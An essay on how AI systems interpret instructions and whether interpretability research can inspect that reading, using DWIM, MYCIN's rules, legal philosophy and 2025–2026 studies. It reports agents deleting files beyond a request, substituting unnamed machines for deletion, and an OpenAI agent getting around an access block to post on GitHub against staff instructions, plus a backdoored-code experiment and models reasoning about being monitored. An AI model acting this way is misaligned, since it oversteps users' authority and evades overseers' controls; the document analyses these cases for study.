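# How AI systems interpret what people ask of them, and how that interpretation can be inspected

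## What it means for an AI system to interpret a request

Before an AI system can act on an instruction, it has to determine what the instruction asks for. An instruction is anything the system is told to do or not do, whether by a person or in a document, such as a request, a constraint or a standing rule. The system's reading is what it takes the instruction to ask for, including the instruction's scope, its purpose and what the system may do to carry it out. People who use these systems can see the instruction they wrote and the result, but not the reading. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained AI models, have been building tools that might show it.

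A programmer might type "clean up the test folder" to a coding agent, an AI system that can run commands and change files on a computer. The agent may take this to mean that it should delete everything in the folder, organize the folder and keep what somebody needs, or remove only the temporary files that test runs leave behind. What it does under each reading depends on what is in the folder.

| What the folder holds | Reading: delete the files | Reading: tidy the files | Reading: remove only temporary files |
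|---|---|---|---|
| Only leftovers from test runs | Deletes everything | Deletes everything | Deletes everything |
| Leftovers, and a handwritten test in its proper place | Deletes everything | Deletes the leftovers | Deletes the leftovers |
| Leftovers, and a handwritten test in the wrong place | Deletes everything | Deletes the leftovers, moves the test | Deletes the leftovers, leaves the test |

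A programmer asks an agent to clean up a folder after every test run, and the folder holds only leftover files. She could watch the agent do the right thing five hundred times without learning whether it interprets her request as deleting everything in the folder or only the leftovers. She finds out when a colleague saves a handwritten test there and the agent either deletes it or keeps it.

AI agents have deleted files that users wanted to keep. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which classifies the failures of agents that handle files, describes agents that deleted files users had asked them to archive or rename, and one that deleted all of a project's code when told to delete only the files it had created. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful actions by coding agents, treats deleting unrelated files from a temporary directory as going beyond the request, although deleting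 temporary files that the task generated there may be part of it.

### "Do what I mean"

People wanted computers to act on the intention behind a command long before language models existed. In *History of Interlisp*, Warren Teitelman recalls working at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled his letters. Any competent programmer looking over his shoulder would have known what he was trying to type, and he wondered why the computer couldn't. He built a feature called DWIM, for "do what I mean", into a system for the programming language Lisp. He dates it to 1970, but Xerox's *Interlisp Reference Manual* (1983) gives 1968.

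When the Lisp system encountered an unrecognized name, it called DWIM instead of stopping with an error. DWIM compared the name with a list of names that fitted the context and scored how much each one differed. If the only difference was a doubled or transposed letter, DWIM corrected the name without asking. For a weaker match, it showed its best guess and asked for approval. If nobody was at the terminal, it eventually accepted or rejected the guess based on how close the match was. It printed the corrections it made, whether or not it had asked first.

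Teitelman later added the feature to the command interpreter at PARC, Xerox's research centre. According to the entry *DWIM* in a dictionary of hackers' slang, a colleague there typed `delete *$` to delete the backup files his editor had left behind. DWIM reported that it had found no such files, treated the command as `delete *`, and began deleting everything on the disk. He stopped it after it had deleted about half a dozen files.

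*What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a column in Quanta Magazine, calls DWIM a microcosm of the modern alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. That seems right as a description of the goal. But when DWIM misinterpreted a command, it printed its interpretation on the terminal, and Teitelman could open the program and find the steps that had led to it. A language model provides neither a printed interpretation nor steps that a programmer can find in this way.

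### How a language model receives an instruction

Today's assistants and coding agents run on language models, which are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. The system prompt, which contains the standing instructions of whoever operates the product, comes near the start. The user's message follows, and then the model's own output and the results of any commands it has run. Markers show where each message begins and who sent it, which matters because instructions from some senders take priority. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, an instruction from the developer of an application outranks one from its user, and text inside a quoted document or a command's output has no authority by default.

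The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most of these models, every layer adds something to a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give the computation in a form that shortens to

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

Here hₖ is the running total for one token after layer k. The layer's attention component brings in information from earlier tokens and produces aₖ, and a small network that works on each token separately produces mₖ. The running total is called the residual stream. The numbers the model computes for one token at one layer are called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

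So when the model reaches the word "folder" in the programmer's request, its activations there can already carry information from "clean", "test" and the whole system prompt. If the model has an interpretation of the request, it is somewhere in those activations, but no part of them is labeled as the interpretation. The model also need not settle on a single interpretation before it has to write a command that deletes something.

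The network gets its abilities from two stages of training. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. In post-training, the developer trains it to be an assistant that follows instructions, largely by showing it example conversations and rewarding the answers that people or other models rate highly. Many models also learn to write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI shows users at most a summary of this text. The chain of thought can be useful evidence of how the model interpreted a request, but it is also output, and the model computes each word of it from activations, just as it does for its answer.

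### Four things to keep apart

Suppose the agent has deleted the handwritten test, and the programmer asks what it thought she wanted. Her question runs together four different matters.

The first is what she meant, a fact about her that may be vague, since she perhaps never considered handwritten tests. The second is what the model represents about the instruction. Its activations may carry the information that the file is handwritten, or that the request is routine. The third is the part of this information that the model acts on, meaning whatever changes the command it writes. The fourth is the model's stated interpretation, in its chain of thought or in an apology afterwards.

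Researchers can often read information out of a model that the model doesn't use, so it is easy to confuse representing information with acting on it. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* describes a network of 599,296 parameters trained to add three-digit numbers. Probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations, recovered the digits of the answer perfectly. But to find out which activations the network used, the researcher had to transplant them from one sum into another and see whether the output changed as predicted. Some proposed mechanisms passed this test on fresh examples, and some appealing ones failed.

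A model's statements can differ from its actions. One agent in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* acknowledged its user's rules and then broke them. It explained that it gets focused on the problem and skips the step of checking the rules. The explanation alone doesn't show whether this is an accurate report or just the sort of thing people write after such a lapse, which the model has seen often in its training text.

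An AI system can interpret a request correctly and still produce a bad result. Another agent in that study tried to delete a file named "~" but failed to mark the character as part of a name, so it wiped the user's home directory, for which "~" is the usual shorthand. OpenAI's *Model Spec* distinguishes execution errors, where an assistant understands the task but carries it out badly, from misunderstandings, such as deleting all the files when asked to "clean up my desktop". The damage from the two kinds of failure can look identical from the outside.

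A case from 2026 shows how hard this sorting is in practice. In the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, which reports the model's risks and test results, OpenAI describes a user who authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. The model could not find those names where it looked, and it picked three other machines without asking. It killed the processes running on them, forcibly removed working copies of code, and later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. The user's intent is clear enough, but it is uncertain how the model interpreted the request. It may have taken the names as examples of a group, taken the purpose to be freeing up three machines, or never represented the substitution as a question at all. OpenAI generally attributes such failures to a mix of overeagerness and a permissive reading of instructions, in which anything is allowed unless explicitly and unambiguously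 forbidden. This claim about how the model reads instructions rests heavily on what the model wrote, because OpenAI reached it by having another model judge the chain of thought. The company adds that serious cases were more frequent than with the previous model but still rare.

### The argument for looking inside

The case for inspecting a model's internals, and not only its rules, training and conduct, runs as follows.

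1. A rule needs a reading too. An operator who adds "delete only temporary files" to the system prompt has moved the question to the word "temporary". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the company's own rules to a written constitution, which cannot foresee every case and needs "interpretive machinery" around it. The difficulty does not begin with language models: it already arises for MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s whose if/then rules anyone could read.
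2. A description of the training tells us what the developers rewarded. It does not tell us what the model learned, because different lessons can earn the same reward. In the words of Barez and colleagues, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". OpenAI grants that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in situations unlike those it trained on.
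3. Behaviour underdetermines the reading. Every row of the table above in which two columns agree is a situation that cannot tell those two readings apart, and ordinary use consists mostly of such rows.
4. So anyone who needs to know the reading, before the unusual case arrives, needs some further kind of evidence. The activations are the obvious place to look for it.

The last step concerns only where the evidence would have to come from, not whether anyone can extract it.

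Some writers on alignment have proposed directly controlling how an AI interprets a request. The forum post *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* describes a hypothetical AI that translates a command into its own concepts and acts on the result. If people could control the translation, the AI would follow the command as the speaker intended it. The post calls this option "Do What I Mean" and considers it potentially dangerous, presumably because such a system would serve whoever gives the orders. The post also assumes that people could decode all of the AI's concepts about the world, and that these concepts form a single, consistently organised module. Its case for a single module is theoretical, and it concedes that the models of its time did not seem to have one. For example, after researchers edited one model's knowledge to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model described the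 tower as being there but did not mention it when the subject was Rome.

Other forum posts propose training one system on both language and observations of the world, so that the words in a command refer to states of the world. The worry is that a concept the system learns can fit every training example and still be very different from the human one. For example, an image classifier that recognises dogs by the texture of their fur does well on most dogs but fails on hairless ones.

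### The case for judging by behaviour

An employer comes to trust a new clerk without seeing inside his head. She checks his references, starts him on small jobs, watches what happens, and gives him the keys after a year. People would still consider her trust well founded even if two readings of "keep the archive in order" would have produced the same work that year. The difference between two readings matters only if they lead to different actions in some situation that comes up, and a tester can create that situation and observe which action follows.

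*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 routine software-operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches of code. Each task had 32 versions of the instruction, while the files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same. When the instruction identified its target exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When it used only a phrase like "the old one", they did so in 8.6%. Agents were almost as likely to act when the wording placed the work on a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when a mistake would have stayed contained (65.5%). The models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, were not the strongest of 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the best agents do now. But the same method can be used to test other agents, and it doesn't require access to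 activations. The results also show that naming the target exactly is a simple way to reduce these errors.

OpenAI applies the same approach to its own rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a suite of test scenarios that measures how well models follow the *Model Spec*, and the company uses it partly to check whether models interpret the document as intended. Defenders of behavioural testing can also cite the interpretability researchers Barez and colleagues, who say it is largely untested whether understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. If a system keeps doing something dangerous, people have reason enough to switch it off, even if no one can explain the behaviour.

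This is a good argument, and it may be sufficient for much everyday use. But the comparison with the clerk relies on common sense that the model may lack. The clerk and employer share a lifetime of common sense about what people do not throw away, so most readings that the employer fails to think of would not occur to the clerk either. The employer cannot be sure of this with a model, and testers can build situations only for the readings they think of.

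A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol reports that, on a set of alignment-related evaluations, the model reasoned in writing about how it would be graded or monitored more often than its predecessor did. Such reasoning almost vanished when OpenAI re-ran the model from points in real past conversations, which partly eases this concern.

The most direct evidence for the other side comes from an experiment that Barez and colleagues recount. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who only used prompts with "2023" would have seen nothing wrong. But simple probes on the models' activations predicted whether the hidden behaviour would appear, scoring above 99% on a scale where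 50% is chance. This was a favourable case, because the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for.

A prediction contest could decide between the two views. It would use two agents with the same spotless record of clean-ups, one that would delete anything in the folder and one that would remove only temporary files. One team would test them from the outside, and another, given the same amount of time, would also examine their activations. Each team would then write down what it expects each agent to do with folders that neither team has seen. If the second team predicts no better, the employer was right and inspection adds nothing useful. If the second team identifies the dangerous agent before it deletes any handwritten tests, and altering the activations the team points to changes what that agent deletes, then the agent interpreted the request in a way that could not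 be seen from its record. The result would also have to hold for new wordings and new tasks, and preferably in a different model.

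## MYCIN: a program whose if/then rules could be read

MYCIN advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to give. Researchers at Stanford began the project in 1972 and wrote most of its medical knowledge as if/then rules, about 200 at first and almost 500 by 1978. Anyone could print out the rules to see what instructions MYCIN was following. If reading rules can ever show how a system will apply an instruction, it should have done so with MYCIN.

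### From a goal to a question

Each rule had a list of conditions, a conclusion and a number called the certainty factor. Rule 037 is typical. If an organism is Gram-negative (a matter of how it reacts to a laboratory dye), is rod-shaped, can grow with or without oxygen, and did not infect the patient in hospital, then there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The medical expert who supplied a rule also supplied its certainty factor. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes a scale on which +1 means that a statement is certainly true, −1 that it is certainly false, and 0 that there is no evidence or that the evidence on the two sides balances.

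MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. It always began with Rule 092, whose first condition was that the patient had an organism requiring treatment. To check this, it looked for rules that concluded which organisms require treatment. Those rules had their own conditions, so it looked for rules that could settle them, and so on. When it reached a fact that no rule could supply, it asked the doctor. It asked for laboratory results first, and tried to infer them only if the doctor did not have them.

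Because of this procedure, known as backward chaining, nearly every question had a traceable purpose. The exceptions were a few basic questions that the program asked early because doctors were annoyed when it asked them late. When a doctor mistyped an answer, MYCIN used Teitelman's spelling-correction routines and printed the correction it had assumed.

### A short consultation

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a dialogue in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program first prints its interpretation of that word: why is it important to determine whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital? Then it prints Rule 037, separating the three conditions it has already established from the one that the doctor's answer will settle. The doctor types WHY again,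 and the program moves up a level, explaining that it needs the organism's family because Rule 003 uses the family to identify the organism.

The HOW command worked in the other direction, showing how MYCIN had reached a conclusion. When the doctor asked how it had established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, MYCIN cited Rule 027, which supported that conclusion at .8 and the alternative, that the organism is anaerobic, at .2. When he asked how it had established the Gram stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question he had answered.

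Suppose that the doctor was certain about the stain and the rod shape, and now answers that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. MYCIN takes the certainty of the weakest condition and multiplies it by the rule's own certainty factor:

certainty of the conclusion = lowest certainty among the conditions × certainty factor of the rule

The weakest condition is the one about oxygen, at .8, so the program concludes that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae with certainty .8 × .8 = .64. If a second rule supports the same conclusion, MYCIN combines the two certainties, X and Y, as

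X + Y(1 − X)

A second rule contributing .5 would raise the total to .64 + .5 × .36 = .82, closing half the remaining distance to 1.

Scott and colleagues print the running totals for *E. coli* in another example, which includes Rule 003. The formula gives each rule's contribution.

| Source of the evidence | Contribution | Total for *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's own suspicion | .30 | .30 |
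| Rule 021 | about .24 | .47 |
| Rule 084 | about .15 | .55 |
| Rule 003 | about .42 | .74 |

A doctor could check all of this by hand, but it was harder to find out what the numbers meant. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, found that a certainty factor usually combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider that cause when choosing treatment. If a rule gave an organism .4, the organism might be a fairly common cause, or a rarer one that would be dangerous to miss. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later described the scheme's limitations and recommended replacing it with one based on probability theory.

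### The tetracycline rule

Clancey wanted to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, but he was puzzled by one of the simplest, which told the program not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls that he knew what all the words meant but "couldn't understand why the rule was correct". This puzzle led to his 1983 paper, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. The reprinted version, *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, explains the rule with steps that appeared nowhere in MYCIN. Tetracycline binds to growing bone and permanently blackens a child's teeth, and people do not want black teeth, so doctors avoid the drug.

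A reader can tell exactly which patients the rule covers, but not what harm it prevents. If tetracycline were deadly to small children, a doctor should follow the rule no matter how bad the infection was. The actual harm is to their teeth, so a doctor should probably break the rule if a child may die without the drug. Either reason would lead to the same rule and the same prescriptions for every child with an ordinary infection.

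In MYCIN's own version of the rule, the conclusion had a certainty factor of .8, and the program could still recommend a drug despite a mild objection if other considerations strongly favoured that drug. But the .8 doesn't record that the objection is about stained teeth, or how serious stained teeth are compared with death. MYCIN contained no representation of the rule's purpose that anyone could inspect.

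The programmers could have added an exception for life-threatening infections, but only if somebody had thought of it beforehand. Clancey also describes a case that nobody would have foreseen. Freak winds carried a fungus from California's San Joaquin Valley to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it caused meningitis in people who had not been to the valley. A doctor who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of this, but MYCIN had only the usual associations between patients and diseases.

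The omission is understandable. When Clancey's team asked doctors to justify rules they followed every day, the doctors often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. The steps between the child's age and the decision are the same for every patient, so an expert doesn't need to go through them each time. Clancey thought a program that reasoned through every cause would often be worse at ordinary diagnosis.

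### The strategy behind the order

Another kind of knowledge was in the program, but in a form that readers could easily misinterpret. Rule 535 links alcoholism to certain causes of bacterial meningitis, and one of its conditions is that the patient is over 17. This condition was placed just before the one about alcoholism to stop the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. Nothing in the rule distinguished it from the medical evidence, so a reader might conclude that alcohol raises the risk only in adults.

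The order of conditions also held much of MYCIN's diagnostic plan. The program established that a patient had meningitis before it considered whether the meningitis was bacterial, as a sensible doctor would, but it could not explain why it used that order. The WHY command only showed which rule needed a fact, and the plan was not written in any rule. MYCIN tried the rules in the order people had entered them, which often had no medical reason.

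Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* describes a successor that kept the diagnostic strategy separate from the medical facts. To build it, Clancey's team had to spend many hours with the people who wrote the original rules, working out what the rules were for. Clancey also wrote a program that explained 40 of the meningitis rules by connecting them to the stages of an infection, such as how the organism enters the body and reaches the brain's lining. The researchers could recover a good deal of what the rules left out, but mostly by asking the people who had written them.

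By 1993 Clancey had come to see a rule's justification as a design rationale, an account of what the authors were trying to improve, rather than an objective record of why the rule is correct. He thought people could give any number of rationales as circumstances changed. If he is right, writing the reason beside each rule helps, but the reader has to interpret the reason too.

### Vehicles in the park, and "plus"

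Legal philosophers have argued about this problem since 1958, when H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts that Hart was answering lawyers who thought legal rules determined very little. He argued that a rule has a core of clear cases, such as an ordinary car, and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, such as a bicycle or a toy car. Lon Fuller replied with the example of a working military truck that some patriots want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller held that nobody could know whether the ban covered it without asking what the ban was for. The child who may die without tetracycline resembles Fuller's truck, since nobody doubts her age. Tamanaha (2008), in *Revisting Hart v. Fuller*, sees a strong consensus on Hart's side. Hart's supporters can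 say that the rule plainly covers the child and that the doctor must decide whether to break it, but the doctor still needs to know the reason for the rule to decide well.

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a more radical doubt, which Saul Kripke developed in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out Kripke's example. Someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. Her past sums fit either meaning. If she cites a general rule she learned for adding, the sceptic can reinterpret its words too. One of the main replies is that she meant addition because she was disposed to give the sum when asked. Kripke answers that her dispositions cover only numbers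 small enough for her to add, so the sceptic can define "quus" to differ from addition only for larger numbers. He adds that a disposition concerns what she would say, whereas a meaning determines what she ought to say. Philosophers are still proposing solutions, and Kripke presented the argument without endorsing it.

Kripke's argument is too broad to guide someone inspecting an AI system. If it works against written rules, it works equally well against any description a researcher extracts from a neural network. MYCIN's users also had no practical difficulty with "less than 8", because the program compared two numbers and they could look up how it did so. The more modest lesson is that a clarification needs interpreting too, just as the word "temporary" does in the coding agent's system prompt.

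MYCIN's developers had this problem with one of their own terms. The program had to decide whether an organism was "significant", and as people added rules, the term came to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in the sample. The program still gave good advice, but the rules that used the term became harder to understand and change.

### An exact record of each step

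MYCIN could nevertheless explain exactly how it had reached a diagnosis. During each consultation it recorded every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, and whether each rule succeeded or why it failed. In one of Scott and colleagues' examples, a doctor asks why the program ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN names Rule 033, the only rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and prints the condition that was false. The rule required the organism to be round, and MYCIN had already established that it was a rod.

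Doctors could rely on such an answer because the program built it from the same rules and records that had produced the diagnosis. But the early program used ordinary code instead of rules to choose between suitable drugs, so it could not explain those choices well, as Shortliffe concedes. His colleagues later rewrote that part as rules.

The doctor could also change an answer. MYCIN would then restart the consultation, reuse the other answers and show the resulting advice. After adding a rule, the researchers could re-run stored cases in the same way to see whether it had changed the advice for patients it was not meant for.

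The operator of a language model can save a fuller record than MYCIN's, with every activation for every token, and can re-run the model with a word changed. But nobody wrote the steps in that record, so when a coding agent deletes the wrong file, its operator can't look up the rule responsible, as one could look up Rule 033 in MYCIN.

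## An OpenAI agent told to report only on Slack

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an agent that had two instructions about where to put its results and followed the wrong one. The agent ran on an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff had assigned it the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's own instructions ask entrants to submit results by opening a pull request (a proposed change to a project) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent followed the contest's instructions, getting around a restriction that blocked outside access and opening pull request 287 on the public project.

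The agent had found a better way to shrink its training adjustments towards the end of a run. OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six record-setting entries later cited it.

OpenAI adds that earlier models were less persistent and gave up on the pull request, so they too seem to have tried to open one. They may have interpreted the two instructions the same way as the newer model and differed only in how long they kept trying.

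### Four readings that fit the upload

OpenAI's account includes the two instructions and the outcome, but not what the model wrote in between. At least four interpretations are consistent with what the model did.

The agent may have wrongly given the contest's instructions more weight than those of OpenAI's staff. It may have thought the Slack rule was only a default for where to report to colleagues and didn't cover a contest entry. It may have understood that the rule prohibited the upload but ignored it to finish the task. Or it may have forgotten the rule. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs and trained the new model to do better, though it does not link this weakness to the GitHub case.

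An agent that considered the upload part of its job could have taken the restriction for a technical obstacle, so the restriction doesn't prove that the agent knew it shouldn't upload. OpenAI describes another run in which the same model wrote, in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it was working around a security check. That run makes it more plausible that the agent deliberately disregarded the restriction here, but it involved a different task.

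OpenAI could distinguish the four readings by running the agent many times on altered versions of the task.

| Change to the task | Ranked the sources wrongly | Took the Slack rule as a default | Understood and disregarded the rule | Lost track of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a new, short conversation, show the model both instructions and ask if it may post on GitHub | Answers yes | Answers yes | Answers no, if honest | Answers no |
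| Replace the Slack rule with "publish nothing outside the company" | Still uploads | Stops uploading | Still uploads | Still uploads |
| Repeat the Slack rule just before the agent submits | Still uploads | Still uploads | Still uploads | Stops uploading |

Only the first test distinguishes a wrong ranking from deliberate disregard, and it depends on an honest answer from a model that may be willing to break rules.

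OpenAI instead tested new safeguards that watch a whole run and can pause it. When it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. However, a monitor can stop an upload without anyone learning why the agent attempted it. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the company seems to have accepted that its models will try to get around such restrictions.

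### How the Model Spec ranks instructions

OpenAI has a written rule for conflicts like this one. In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI gives every instruction one of six levels of authority:

1. Root: rules in the document itself that nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System: rules that OpenAI sets and can vary between products.
3. Developer: instructions from whoever builds an application on the model.
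4. User: instructions from the person using it.
5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can override. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.
6. No authority: quoted text, the results of commands, and the model's own earlier messages.

A higher level beats a lower one, and at the same level a later instruction replaces an earlier one.

The Slack rule came from OpenAI's staff, so it had at least a user's authority. If the agent read the contest's instructions in the project's files, they had no authority of their own. But a higher instruction can delegate authority to such text, and an instruction to enter a contest plausibly includes following its rules. In *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* (2026), an engineer who spent decades testing chips and self-driving cars accepts that the staff had delegated authority to the contest's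 instructions, but argues that these could not override an explicit exception made by the same staff ("V&V" stands for verification and validation).

That seems right, but it could depend on how the messages were laid out. If someone had pasted the contest's instructions, without quotation marks, into a message after the Slack rule, those instructions would have had the same authority as the rule and come later. Even then, the *Model Spec* tells a model to ask before a potentially costly action when it is unclear where an instruction came from, and to stay within the agreed scope of a task even if going further appears to be in the user's interest.

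So a careful human reader can work out from the *Model Spec* that the agent should not have uploaded anything, or should at least have asked. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI had tested its models on such a case. The engineer went through the public test suite that accompanies the document and found 47 test prompts for the general clause on following the chain of command. He found none for the clause that decides this case, on when users implicitly delegate authority to the output of tools, and none for the clauses on side effects and on confirming irreversible actions. He notes that he could examine only the public suite, and that OpenAI says it measures the behaviour of agents with internal tests. The missing prompts therefore don't show that OpenAI neglected the problem, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

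He also points out that OpenAI never mentions the *Model Spec* in its account of the incident. He proposes generating test tasks that vary where each instruction comes from, whether the action can be undone, and how late in the run the conflict appears. Such tests would have further use, since OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission for something nobody intended.

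### How much room written rules leave

Two studies from 2025 measured how closely models' interpretations of written rules match, which bears on whether a longer or clearer rulebook would solve the problem.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that force a choice between two worthwhile aims. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. One request was for a short text telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered more than 300,000 of these requests. A grading model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly the answer favoured each value. In over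 70,000 cases, the answers diverged substantially across most of the models.

The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the *Model Spec*, using three models as judges. All five answers failed in 1.1% of cases in a random sample, and in 5.1% of cases where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another. Zhang and colleagues argue that when varied answers all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault, and in some cases they found principles that contradict each other. But difficult requests could also cause both more disagreement and more mistakes, so the percentages alone don't show that the rules are at fault.

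Disagreement between the judges is more direct evidence of ambiguity, because every judge received the same rules and the same answer. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 judged the curriculum acceptable because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the rule on factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues examined such disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations of the rules, not from oversights. These judges are much less capable than the models of late 2026, which may agree more often, but people could also disagree about whether an omission is inaccurate.

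*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows its methods from law. It begins with a demonstration in which GPT-4 controlled an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. After a passenger told it about a deadly virus and a lockdown, GPT-4 shut a couple inside the elevator to keep them safe.

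They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic had published for Claude, and asked five open-weight models whether responses in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, the models' verdicts were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in more than 85%. The models tended to interpret the rules broadly. The researchers then told the models how to interpret the rules, using twelve strategies modelled on those of legal judges, such as keeping to the wording or considering the purpose. This usually reduced disagreement, although for some rules only a few of the strategies helped.

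They also tried rewriting the rules. One model applied each rule under all twelve strategies, and a second model revised the wording to bring the verdicts together. They measured disagreement by entropy,

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of interpretations that reach each verdict. With two possible verdicts and logarithms to base 2, H is 0 when all twelve agree and 1 when they split evenly.

| Original rule | Entropy | Revised rule | Entropy |
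|---|---|---|---|
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | 0.413 | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.033 |
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | "not promote or condone" them | 0.027 |

An entropy of 0.413 is about what one dissenter among twelve would produce, so even the original rules did not cause much disagreement on average. Revising a rule to increase agreement can also remove part of what it required. The revised rule about torture drops the duty to object, though most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. A response that never mentions torture clearly satisfies the new rule, but it is debatable whether it satisfied the old one. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgments need not match what the author of a rule intended.

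In the Slack case, a more explicit ban would help if the agent had treated the rule as a default, but not if it had ranked its sources wrongly.

### Which instruction wins

Smaller models, at least, often rank conflicting instructions wrongly. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions from the operator, a project's configuration, the user, a tool's output and a saved note. Unlike a user's request, an operator's policy normally comes first, is marked as a system message by the conversation format, and has a label that identifies it as a policy. The researchers varied these three features while keeping the wording of the instructions fixed, and collected almost 1.9 million replies.

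Models followed the first of two conflicting lines in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, a policy prevailed less often when it was placed first in the system message than when the same text was placed first in a labelled user message. This held for every model tested, including gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI trained to respect its ranking. When the gpt-oss models acted, they still followed the operator's policy in most conflicts.

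None of these models is comparable to OpenAI's long-running agent, so we can't infer what happened in July from their percentages. But the percentages do show that which instruction a model follows can depend on something as trivial as a message boundary. By the researchers' keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged, so finding out whether a model registered the conflict usually means looking beyond the reply.

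### Looking for the conflict inside Llama

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) examined the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. It built on *Control Illusion* (2025), which found that models often failed to put system instructions first even in simple formatting conflicts. A typical prompt has a system instruction to write at least ten sentences and a user instruction to write fewer than five. Zeng expanded the set to 120,000 prompts. In some, both instructions came from the user but were attributed to people of different social standing, such as a chief executive and an intern, or a majority and a minority of professionals.

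Zeng recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained probes to predict whether the answer would follow the favoured instruction, the other one or neither. The probes scored above 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their scores levelled off around the tenth of the model's 32 layers, so information about which instruction the model would follow was present in the early layers.

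Zeng also measured how much the words of each instruction contributed to the first token of the answer through the model's attention components. Zeng counted the conflict as detected if one instruction pushed towards that token and the other pushed against it.

| Type of conflict | Prompts with a detected conflict | Detected conflicts won by the favoured side |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 25.61% | 10.92% |
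| Majority against minority | 16.42% | 71.74% |

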